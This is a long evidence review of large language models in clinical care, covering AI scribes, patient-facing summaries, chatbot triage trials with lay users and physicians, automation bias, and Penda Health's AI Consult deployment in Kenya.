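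In a September 2026 review, Huang and colleagues collected 101 studies of reports that models wrote or helped to write, mostly about medical images. They judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias and 86 to be at high or serious risk. No two studies of the same outcome were similar enough to combine. In one chest X-ray study, experts accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. Findings were missed in 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports. The similarity is not very reassuring, since both rates are above one in six.

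The other review covers letters to patients after clinic visits. Sheldon, Wadodkar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, found only seven studies, five of them with invented patients or scripted visits. They report that the letters preserved 10% to 100% of the information. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things with different models. The 10% was the worst result for ChatGPT-3.5 on invented skin cancer cases, and the 100% came from 23 real letters that ChatGPT-4 simplified.

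In one study, models invented dates for removing a plaster cast. In another, ChatGPT described every complication of cosmetic surgery as rare, including the common ones. Both errors would read well to a patient. Human-written letters also left information out. In a study of four scripted consultations, they contained 58.8% of the expected information, compared with 92.6% for ChatGPT-4o. Four consultations are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason to test the usual human documents the same way.

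### What scribes change for clinicians

Scribes, which are software that records a visit and drafts the note, have better trial evidence than any other kind of summary. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months and, according to the trade magazine 24x7, covered 72,000 visits. The main outcome was the time physicians spent writing each note, which the record system logs.

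Nabla cut that time by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of their visits, so the trial measured the effect of having a scribe available. If the whole reduction came from the visits in which they used Nabla, then Nabla cut writing time in those visits by about a third.

In the surveys, however, DAX users improved by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale of task load and Nabla users by 31.7, according to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. DAX saved almost no time, yet it brought at least as much relief as Nabla, which did save time. Perhaps physicians find it less tiring to correct a note than to write one, or to listen without typing. They also knew whether they had received a scribe, and those who got a tool they had hoped for may have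 answered more favorably.

Afshar and colleagues (2025) used a different design, a stepped wedge, in which every participant eventually gets the tool, at a randomly assigned time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that in this trial of 66 practitioners, exhaustion fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale and documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* adds that note quality did not decline and billing codes became more accurate.

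Studies without random assignment found changes in the same direction, but it is less certain that the scribes caused them. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems, and the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The study had no control group, and novelty could explain some of the fall over such a short period. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports on five US hospitals over more than two years. Clinicians with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% reduction, and saw half a patient more each week. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, told RheumNow that time savings of this size are unlikely to fully explain the change in burnout.

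The time savings are also less certain than individual studies suggest. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden* pooled the studies of documentation time and found an average reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. An older programme that put human scribes into two emergency departments cut documentation time by 36%. The setting was different and the scribes were used much more heavily, but the result shows how much time clinicians can save when someone else finishes the note.

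These trials provide little evidence about errors. In the trial by Lukac and colleagues, physicians using the two scribes reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild safety event. Both findings include only what busy physicians noticed. Based on Asgari's numbers, most errors would be omissions, which are the hardest to notice.

### The work of correcting a draft

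A model's draft saves time only if correcting it is quicker than writing from scratch. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a primary care simulation, documentation fell from 36.3% to 11.2% of the visit with an AI scribe, but visits were not significantly shorter, partly because clinicians had to review and edit the notes. Huang and colleagues describe a brain MRI study in which AI assistance reduced reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but AI drafts of the report's conclusion increased editing time.

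Studies that ignore the work of editing AI drafts overstate the benefit. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* records whether anyone edited the draft in each study. In some, including a simulation with 60 intensive care staff, no one did or it was unclear.

Correction time also depends on the type of text. Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study of drafts that physicians corrected before sending. Messages that interpreted clinical results took the longest to fix, but scheduling corrections were so frequent that they took more time in total. A developer could avoid much of this work by connecting the model to the appointment calendar, without improving the model's medical ability.

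Researchers often report edit distance, the amount of text that the clinician changed. Software can log it for every note, but a low edit distance can mean either that the draft was accurate or that the clinician didn't read it carefully enough to catch the errors. To find out which, someone has to compare a sample of the signed notes with recordings of the visits.

### What summaries change for patients

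Patients seem to understand plain-language versions better. *Effects of large language model-generated, patient-oriented discharge summaries on patient activation* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a hospital in Wuppertal, Germany. In the trial, 64 patients received the standard discharge summary and 64 received a version that GPT-4o had rewritten and the treating physician had checked. Patient activation, a questionnaire score for people's knowledge, skills and confidence in looking after themselves, was 9.6 points higher with the rewritten version (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1).

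That is a clear effect for a cheap intervention. But activation is a surrogate outcome, and the researchers measured it at discharge, before the patients had to manage on their own. Earlier studies link higher activation to fewer problems after leaving hospital, but patients with higher activation may also differ in income, education or health, so raising activation with a better leaflet may not have the same effect.

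Other studies found similar gains in understanding. *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries* (Xi, 2026) reports that comprehension improved most among patients with limited health literacy, both in their own opinion and on objective measures. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients who did not know who had written each text found AI summaries clearer than the radiologists' reports and trusted the two about equally.

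A Munich trial gave some patients with cancer an AI-simplified version of their CT report. ReachMD's *AI Revolutionizes Patient Understanding of CT Reports* (2025) gives an average reading time of two minutes instead of seven for the 200 patients. Clinicians found inaccuracies in 6% of the AI's output and corrected them before any patient saw it. The result therefore applies only when a clinician checks every report, and a hospital that skips this check can't count on the same safety. The ASCO Post describes the trial as quasi-randomised and open-label, meaning allocation wasn't strictly random and people knew who had received which version.

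These studies compared the AI's text with documents written for doctors, which almost any plain version would beat. In a Croatian trial, *No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026), 133 patients instead read either ChatGPT-4o's summaries of research on exercise and psychological support or plain-language summaries written by people. Comprehension, trust and the intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly overall. The trial tested summaries of research rather than of records, but its results suggest that most of the benefit comes from plain language, whoever writes it. A model can, however, write a plain version for every patient, which few hospitals have the staff to do.

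Other researchers have tested whether plain summaries improve the conversation with the doctor. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) reports that patients who received a summary before seeing a neurosurgeon rated the interaction as better. *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (Redacción Médica, 2026) describes a German study, very probably the same one, that found a modest gain in satisfaction and shorter consultations but did not examine patients' health.

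The design probably follows a protocol from Dresden, *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025), for a trial of 300 neurosurgery outpatients. Half would receive a summary of their referral documents that a Claude-based system wrote and a person checked against the originals. Patients would rate the interaction right after the consultation, with no follow-up, and neither they nor their doctors would be blinded. One of the researchers has ties to Simply Onno, the company that developed the system.

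A shorter consultation that patients like better is worth having, even if their health stays the same. But the trial can't show whether patients chose more suitable treatments or remembered the plan a month later. It also can't show that the summaries would be safe without a human check, since the protocol required one for every summary.

The trials therefore provide fairly good evidence that scribes make clinicians' work less tiring, weaker evidence that they save much time, and good evidence that plain summaries help patients understand their documents. They provide no comparable evidence about patients' health. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, from Lukac and colleagues' own university, calls for longer studies at several centres that measure the quality and cost of care.

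### A test of harm

Counting errors shows how often summaries are wrong, and trials of writing time show whether clinicians like having them. To find out whether the errors matter, researchers have to watch people make decisions using only a summary that the researchers know is missing something important.

Such a test could start from real, anonymised records. For each one, a panel of specialists reads everything and agrees on the right decision, such as ordering the scan for the woman's second aneurysm. The researchers then prepare the full record, an accurate summary, the same summary without the decisive fact, and a summary containing a plausible fabrication. They should copy the planted errors from ones that models have made, because an absurd error would be too easy to spot.

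Each clinician decides every case once, seeing only one version of it, and the versions rotate among the clinicians. The clinicians get about as much time as a normal clinic allows. Most summaries should be intact, because readers who keep finding errors will start to search for them. The outcome is the share of wrong decisions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians decide wrongly in 10% of cases when they have an accurate summary, 40% when the summary omits the decisive fact, and 14% when they have the full record but too little time to catch everything in it. If 5% of real summaries omit such a fact, the average error rate with summaries is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%, which is better than with the full record. If 20% omit one, the rate is 16%, which is worse. The two error rates are equal when about 13% of summaries omit a decisive fact. An omission rate from a study like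 Asgari's means little without such a threshold, which will differ from task to task.

The group with the full record is essential. Without it, a researcher would only confirm that omissions cause wrong decisions, and could not tell whether the summary is worse than what clinicians do now. For studies in which AI questions patients before a visit, *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* similarly recommends comparing the AI's summary with a brief form that reaches the clinician at the same stage. It also recommends counting missed concerns and corrections, and measuring the time until the right person learns of an urgent problem. It warns that reviewers' ratings don't show whether triage improves.

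The readers who evaluate a summary should be like the people who will use it. Family doctors who never met the patient should evaluate discharge summaries. Readers of a scribe's note should include a colleague who takes over the patient, because the clinician who held the visit can fill gaps from memory. Patients, including some with limited health literacy, should evaluate the versions written for patients. A researcher could leave one warning sign out of a patient's version, ask the patients what they would do if that symptom appeared at home, and give them the complete version before they leave.

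## Testing the model together with the people who use it

Unlike someone reading a summary, a person who asks a model for advice has to describe the problem, so information can get lost in the question as well as in the answer. To measure this loss, researchers randomly assign people to work through vignettes with or without a model, and also give the same vignettes directly to the model. Suppose people get 50% of the cases right alone and 60% with the model, while the model alone gets 90%. The model improves people's scores by 10 points, but they still score 30 points below the model alone. An exam score corresponds only to the model's result when it works alone.

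### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran this test with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and revised them until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right, from self-care at home to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and their combined lists became the answer key. Naming any one listed condition counted as correct, and wrong guesses were not penalised.

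Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios and was paid £2.25. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3 and one with Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. A fourth, the control group, could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
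|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better at naming a condition than the people who had a model. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%. It was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions. The groups didn't differ significantly in their choice of care. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, about twice what blind guessing would give, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

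The drop from 95% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much accuracy is lost when people use the models. A model working alone can list many conditions and needs only one to match, while participants listed 1.33 on average. The gap is smaller for the choice of care, which allows only one answer. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so about 43% of the time. Llama 3 alone did better than its users on that measure, but the difference could be due to chance.

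### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, compared with 94.7% when it was given the whole scenario, so it had not received some of the information it needed. Its users named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, so roughly half of the relevant suggestions did not make it into their final answers.

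A model's rank when tested alone didn't carry over to its conversations with users. Command R+ was the weakest model on its own but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation (73.2%), although that lead could be due to chance. Its users still named the fewest relevant conditions.

Users found it hard to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if users had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

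The researchers then read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only partial information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One user with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the reply. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against it.

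Doctors take a history to learn facts that patients don't volunteer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot that waits for users to volunteer the facts misses much of what a history would provide.

The models also misinterpreted information they did receive. In two conversations, the model focused on a minor term in the user's message ("Saudi Arabia" and "pre-eclampsia"). In two others, it first answered correctly, then added wrong answers as the user supplied details. One model gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

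Two participants had the same illness as the woman with the sudden headache. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o responded well to that decisive detail. Its advice to the first person was still dangerous, because those three symptoms together can also mean meningitis, and it could have asked how quickly the headache came on.

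### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA exam questions that matched the scenarios and found that each model's accuracy on them was largely uncorrelated with its users' accuracy on the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The lack of correlation is much weaker evidence than the size of these gaps, because some scenarios had very few matching questions (ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage, six for tinnitus), and noise alone would hide a modest relationship.

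Developers often test chatbots on simulated patients, which are cheaper than people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right care in 57.3%, doing much better than the real participants on both measures. They also varied far less than the real participants. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did.

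The simulations also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another in choosing care, real people scored only about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. This is probably because a simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and takes in every word of the reply. Newer simulators may imitate forgetful or hurried people more convincingly, but researchers would have to check them against real users before relying on them.

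### Doctors with a model

Doctors know which facts matter and can judge a list of diagnoses, but the first well-known trial did not show that they lose less of the model's accuracy than lay users do. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so the model couldn't have seen them. All the physicians could use their normal references, and half also had GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

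Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so part of the gap may come from skill in prompting. Other suggested reasons include physicians sticking to their first idea. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

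*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested physicians on decisions with no single right answer, such as what to do about a lung nodule found by accident. Nature Medicine published the trial in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The 46 physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and the 46 without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case. Wrong answers lost no points, so longer answers could score higher, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for some of the gain.

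Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Participants in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from the model and could revise their answer. They had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the other group and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

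Part of the 20-point gain comes from a weak comparison, because the control group had no other references to consult. Before seeing any advice, the AI group was right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the control group, perhaps because they put less effort into a first answer when they knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between groups is therefore a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

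| Trial | Without the model | With the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The last column divides the physicians' gain by the gap between the model and unaided physicians. The resulting share is a rough guide. In the management trial, the gap was only 8 points and rested on 25 answers from the model, so the true share could be very different. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another October 2026 review, suggests that the results of the two GPT-4 trials may differ because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model. The trials can't show which of these factors caused the difference.

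Less experienced users may gain more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases with a model and 32.4% without. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% with the model and 0% without. Unlike Bean's participants, the students had enough training to recognise a plausible answer.

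Pooling the trials hasn't settled how much models help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies, with only two or three for each outcome. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the true effect could be a large harm or a large benefit. Combined scores for diagnosis and management rose by 4.88 points (0.65 to 9.12), which is statistically significant. But the prediction interval, where the result of a new study would probably fall, runs from −32 to +41, so the average gain is a poor guide to what another hospital would see. The model saved no time overall. It improved documents, but according to the abstract, about 26% to 36% still contained factual errors.

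### Ignoring right advice and following wrong advice

Under-reliance means that a user rejects correct advice, and over-reliance, or automation bias, means that a user accepts incorrect advice. To tell them apart, researchers need to record what the user thought before seeing the advice and whether the advice was correct.

The kidney trial tested doctors together with GPT-5. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong, so they rejected or overlooked good advice slightly more than half the time. Uptake can also be low in working clinics, as Agweyu and colleagues found in Kenya. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar problem with image-reading software. In one experiment, an AI model beat most of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but the radiologists did no better on average with its help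 because they gave its output too little weight.

The kidney trial may have underestimated over-reliance on GPT-5. Only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 appears to include all correct first answers, even those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. The rate should be based only on cases where the doctor was right and GPT-5 was wrong. There must be fewer of those, so the rate could be a good deal higher.

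Good models make few mistakes, so some researchers add errors to a model's advice to test how users respond. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Half could consult sound recommendations from ChatGPT-4o on six cases, while the other half could consult recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six. The physicians scored 84.9% with the sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether a tool that is wrong half the time is worse than no tool.

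Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied an assistant's own mistakes in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them.

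The best estimate of over-reliance is therefore the 17-point difference, not the 55.8%, and even that difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The assistant still raised the share of consultations with the right diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

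Whether doctors lose more by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice depends on how often the model is right. In an invented example, doctors alone are right 60% of the time, accept half of all good corrections, and abandon a third of their right answers when the advice is wrong. With a model that is right 90% of the time, independently of the doctor, they gain 18 percentage points (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5) and lose 2 (0.6 × 0.1 × ⅓). With a model that is right 60% of the time, they gain 12 and lose 8. As models improve, ignored good advice accounts for more of the loss. The independence assumption overstates the model's benefit, though, because models often get the same cases wrong as doctors do.

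### Old models, healthy participants and tidy cases

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's chatbots are far stronger, so the figure of 34.5% is probably out of date. But more medical knowledge could hardly have raised it, since the three older models already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario. An improvement has to come from asking better questions and giving clearer answers. Newer models may well do both, and a new trial could measure whether they do. It would also need new scenarios, because Bean and colleagues have put theirs online and newer models may have trained on them.

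The kidney trial shows that a large gap can persist with a stronger model, at least when doctors see a fixed suggestion and can't discuss it. A newer product can also give poor advice when user error isn't the cause. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer tool, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. The cases were structured vignettes, and the tool may respond differently to ordinary messages.

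Bean's participants weren't ill, either. A real patient can press on the sore spot to answer a follow-up question, and has more reason to read the reply carefully than someone paid £2.25 to take part, but may also be frightened, in pain or confused. The control group imagined their symptoms too, so the comparison between groups is fair to that extent. But acting may be a bigger disadvantage in a chat than in a web search, because a chatbot can ask for details that the participant has to look up or invent.

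*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker that offers either a questionnaire or a chat. The logs record the advice and what users said they would do next, but they contain no confirmed diagnosis, so the advice cannot be checked for accuracy. Users also chose the format themselves, so differences between questionnaire and chat sessions may reflect who chose each one. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that studies of whether people follow chatbot advice also rely largely on stated intentions.

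The physician trials have a different problem, because they use written cases in which a clinician has already selected and arranged the facts. The "model alone" result therefore also depends on the people who wrote the case and the prompt. In a clinic, somebody first has to examine the patient, so GPT-4's 92% is a poor argument for leaving the doctor out. Written cases also leave out part of what doctors contribute, which is finding the facts. The Spanish study is more realistic in this respect, since the doctors had to ask for every symptom, although the patients were simulated and the cases deliberately hard.

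### Training and design that narrow the gap

Changing how doctors and models work together seems to help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 other US physicians using the same cases and scoring as Goh's diagnosis trial. The physicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own opinion and then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the model's view, and 85% when the model went first. The model alone scored 87%.

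The 75% comes from the initial answers of the physicians who went before the model, so the trial had no separate control group. In the transcripts, the model's analysis seemed to lean towards the physician's answer, although Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case independently first. This would make it a poor second opinion. Software could avoid the problem by having the model commit to an answer before it receives the physician's.

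The effect of training is harder to assess. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without. The model helped these trained physicians a great deal, but the trial doesn't show how much the course added. The Pakistani trial with planted errors shows that a 20-hour course doesn't prevent over-reliance.

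Warnings at the moment of decision may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The rating averaged the assessments of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating can only warn of a mistake that the other models detect, so it would probably work less well on errors that all of them tend to make.

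One option is to teach members of the public before they use a chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this in China with 2,113 participants. Those who took an online lesson first had higher scores for health awareness (2.95 against 2.34), but these scores don't show whether people would choose the right care.

The other option is to have the chatbot ask more questions. To address the loss that Bean and colleagues saw in the transcripts, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that asks for missing details and keeps its best answer so far in a separate column, described in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. In a blinded comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this version and the ordinary model, in random order. They rated the questioning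 version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. But the study measured people's opinions, not whether they reached the right conclusion, and the two can differ. In Bean's trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they had named fewer of the relevant conditions.

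## What studies in working clinics have found

Researchers have to study models in use to learn what happens to patients, because experiments with vignettes end when the participant gives an answer. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for randomised trials in which patients, clinicians or members of the public used generative AI for a medical purpose. By early April 2026 they had found 73 trials, with 24,150 participants in total. Two of the reports came out in 2023 and 39 in 2025.

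Most of these trials are small, with a median of 100 participants and a maximum of 2,671. The Kenyan trial, which appeared after the search ended, had 9,691 patients, 40% as many as the 73 trials combined.

Not all of the 73 trials took place in clinics. Of the 74 reports (one trial produced two), 17 (23%) used vignettes or standardised scenarios. The most common purpose was to inform or educate patients and the public (33 reports), followed by mental health support (14), advice to clinicians (14) and documentation (12). Chen and colleagues counted only 19 trials because they included only those with real patient data and stopped in September 2025.

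Seventeen of the 74 reports fully stated which version of the model they tested. To meet this standard, a report had to say, among other things, whether the version had changed during the trial. The earlier finding that half of trials named their version probably reflects a less strict standard.

Averaging such different trials would mean little. Following one tool through several studies is more informative, and the Kenyan tool has the longest record.

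### Advice at the press of a button

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians pressed a button in the electronic record to send their notes to GPT-4o and read its feedback. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool.

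The reviewers judged that 99% of the responses agreed with local guidelines. They found fabrications in 50 responses (3.4%), and several of these were misread abbreviations. The model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". In 62% of visits, clinicians changed nothing in their notes after reading the feedback.

In 115 visits (7.8%), the reviewers found potentially harmful advice, which they rated a major concern in 37. Some of it reached the final notes in 67 visits, though later checks found no patient who had come to harm. The feedback also reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 visits (8.0%). According to the abstract, the risk was "fully mitigated" in all 118, but according to the detailed results, this happened in only 67.

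| | Fully | Partly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice taken into the final notes | 25 | 42 | 67 |
| Risk in the clinician's own notes removed | 67 | 51 | 118 |

The tool therefore seems to have helped somewhat more often than it harmed. Agweyu and colleagues were more worried that clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, while risks in the clinicians' own notes were reduced in only 22% of the visits that had them.

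This is probably because the bad advice was easier to follow, not because clinicians preferred it. When the researchers audited the cases with major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow advice like that by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means reopening the notes and changing the plan, perhaps after already telling the patient something different.

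One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, so the count depends partly on who the reviewers were. The review also had no comparison group, and clinicians might have corrected some of their notes anyway.

Unused advice was the more common problem. In 362 visits, the tool gave helpful guidance but clinicians left a risk in place. That was about three times the number of visits in which the tool reduced a risk.

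### Fewer errors, and much the same patients

In January 2025, Penda rebuilt AI Consult to run automatically whenever a clinician finished a field in the record, so clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The tool returned a green, yellow or red signal, and a red signal opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge. Penda then gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics.

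*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. OpenAI paid for the study and helped with the analysis, and some of the authors work for OpenAI or Penda. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The error rates below are based on the reductions the paper reports for March and April.

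| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Even with the tool, the reviewers found a treatment error in about half of the visits. This suggests that their standard was demanding, that the clinics had a lot of room to improve, or both.

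In February, the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who couldn't see its output, so it could compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. The rate was 35% to 40% in both groups at first, so clinicians with the tool were often missing the alerts or not acting on them. Penda then told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues' and had experienced users coach them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts in those weeks, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the coaching and how much from better software.

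The physicians rated what clinicians wrote, which may differ from what the clinicians did. By April, notes were about 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other group. A clinician who had always asked about fever, but wrote down the answer only after an alert, would appear to have made one fewer error. This could explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. It is less of a problem for treatment, because clinicians order drugs through the record.

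Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement tends to obscure a real difference and rarely creates a false one, so the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors are fairly good evidence that care improved.

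Patients reported similar outcomes whether or not their clinician had the tool. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call, and those who didn't may have been doing better or worse than those who did. Unplanned return visits were also about equal, at 6.0% with the tool and 6.2% without it.

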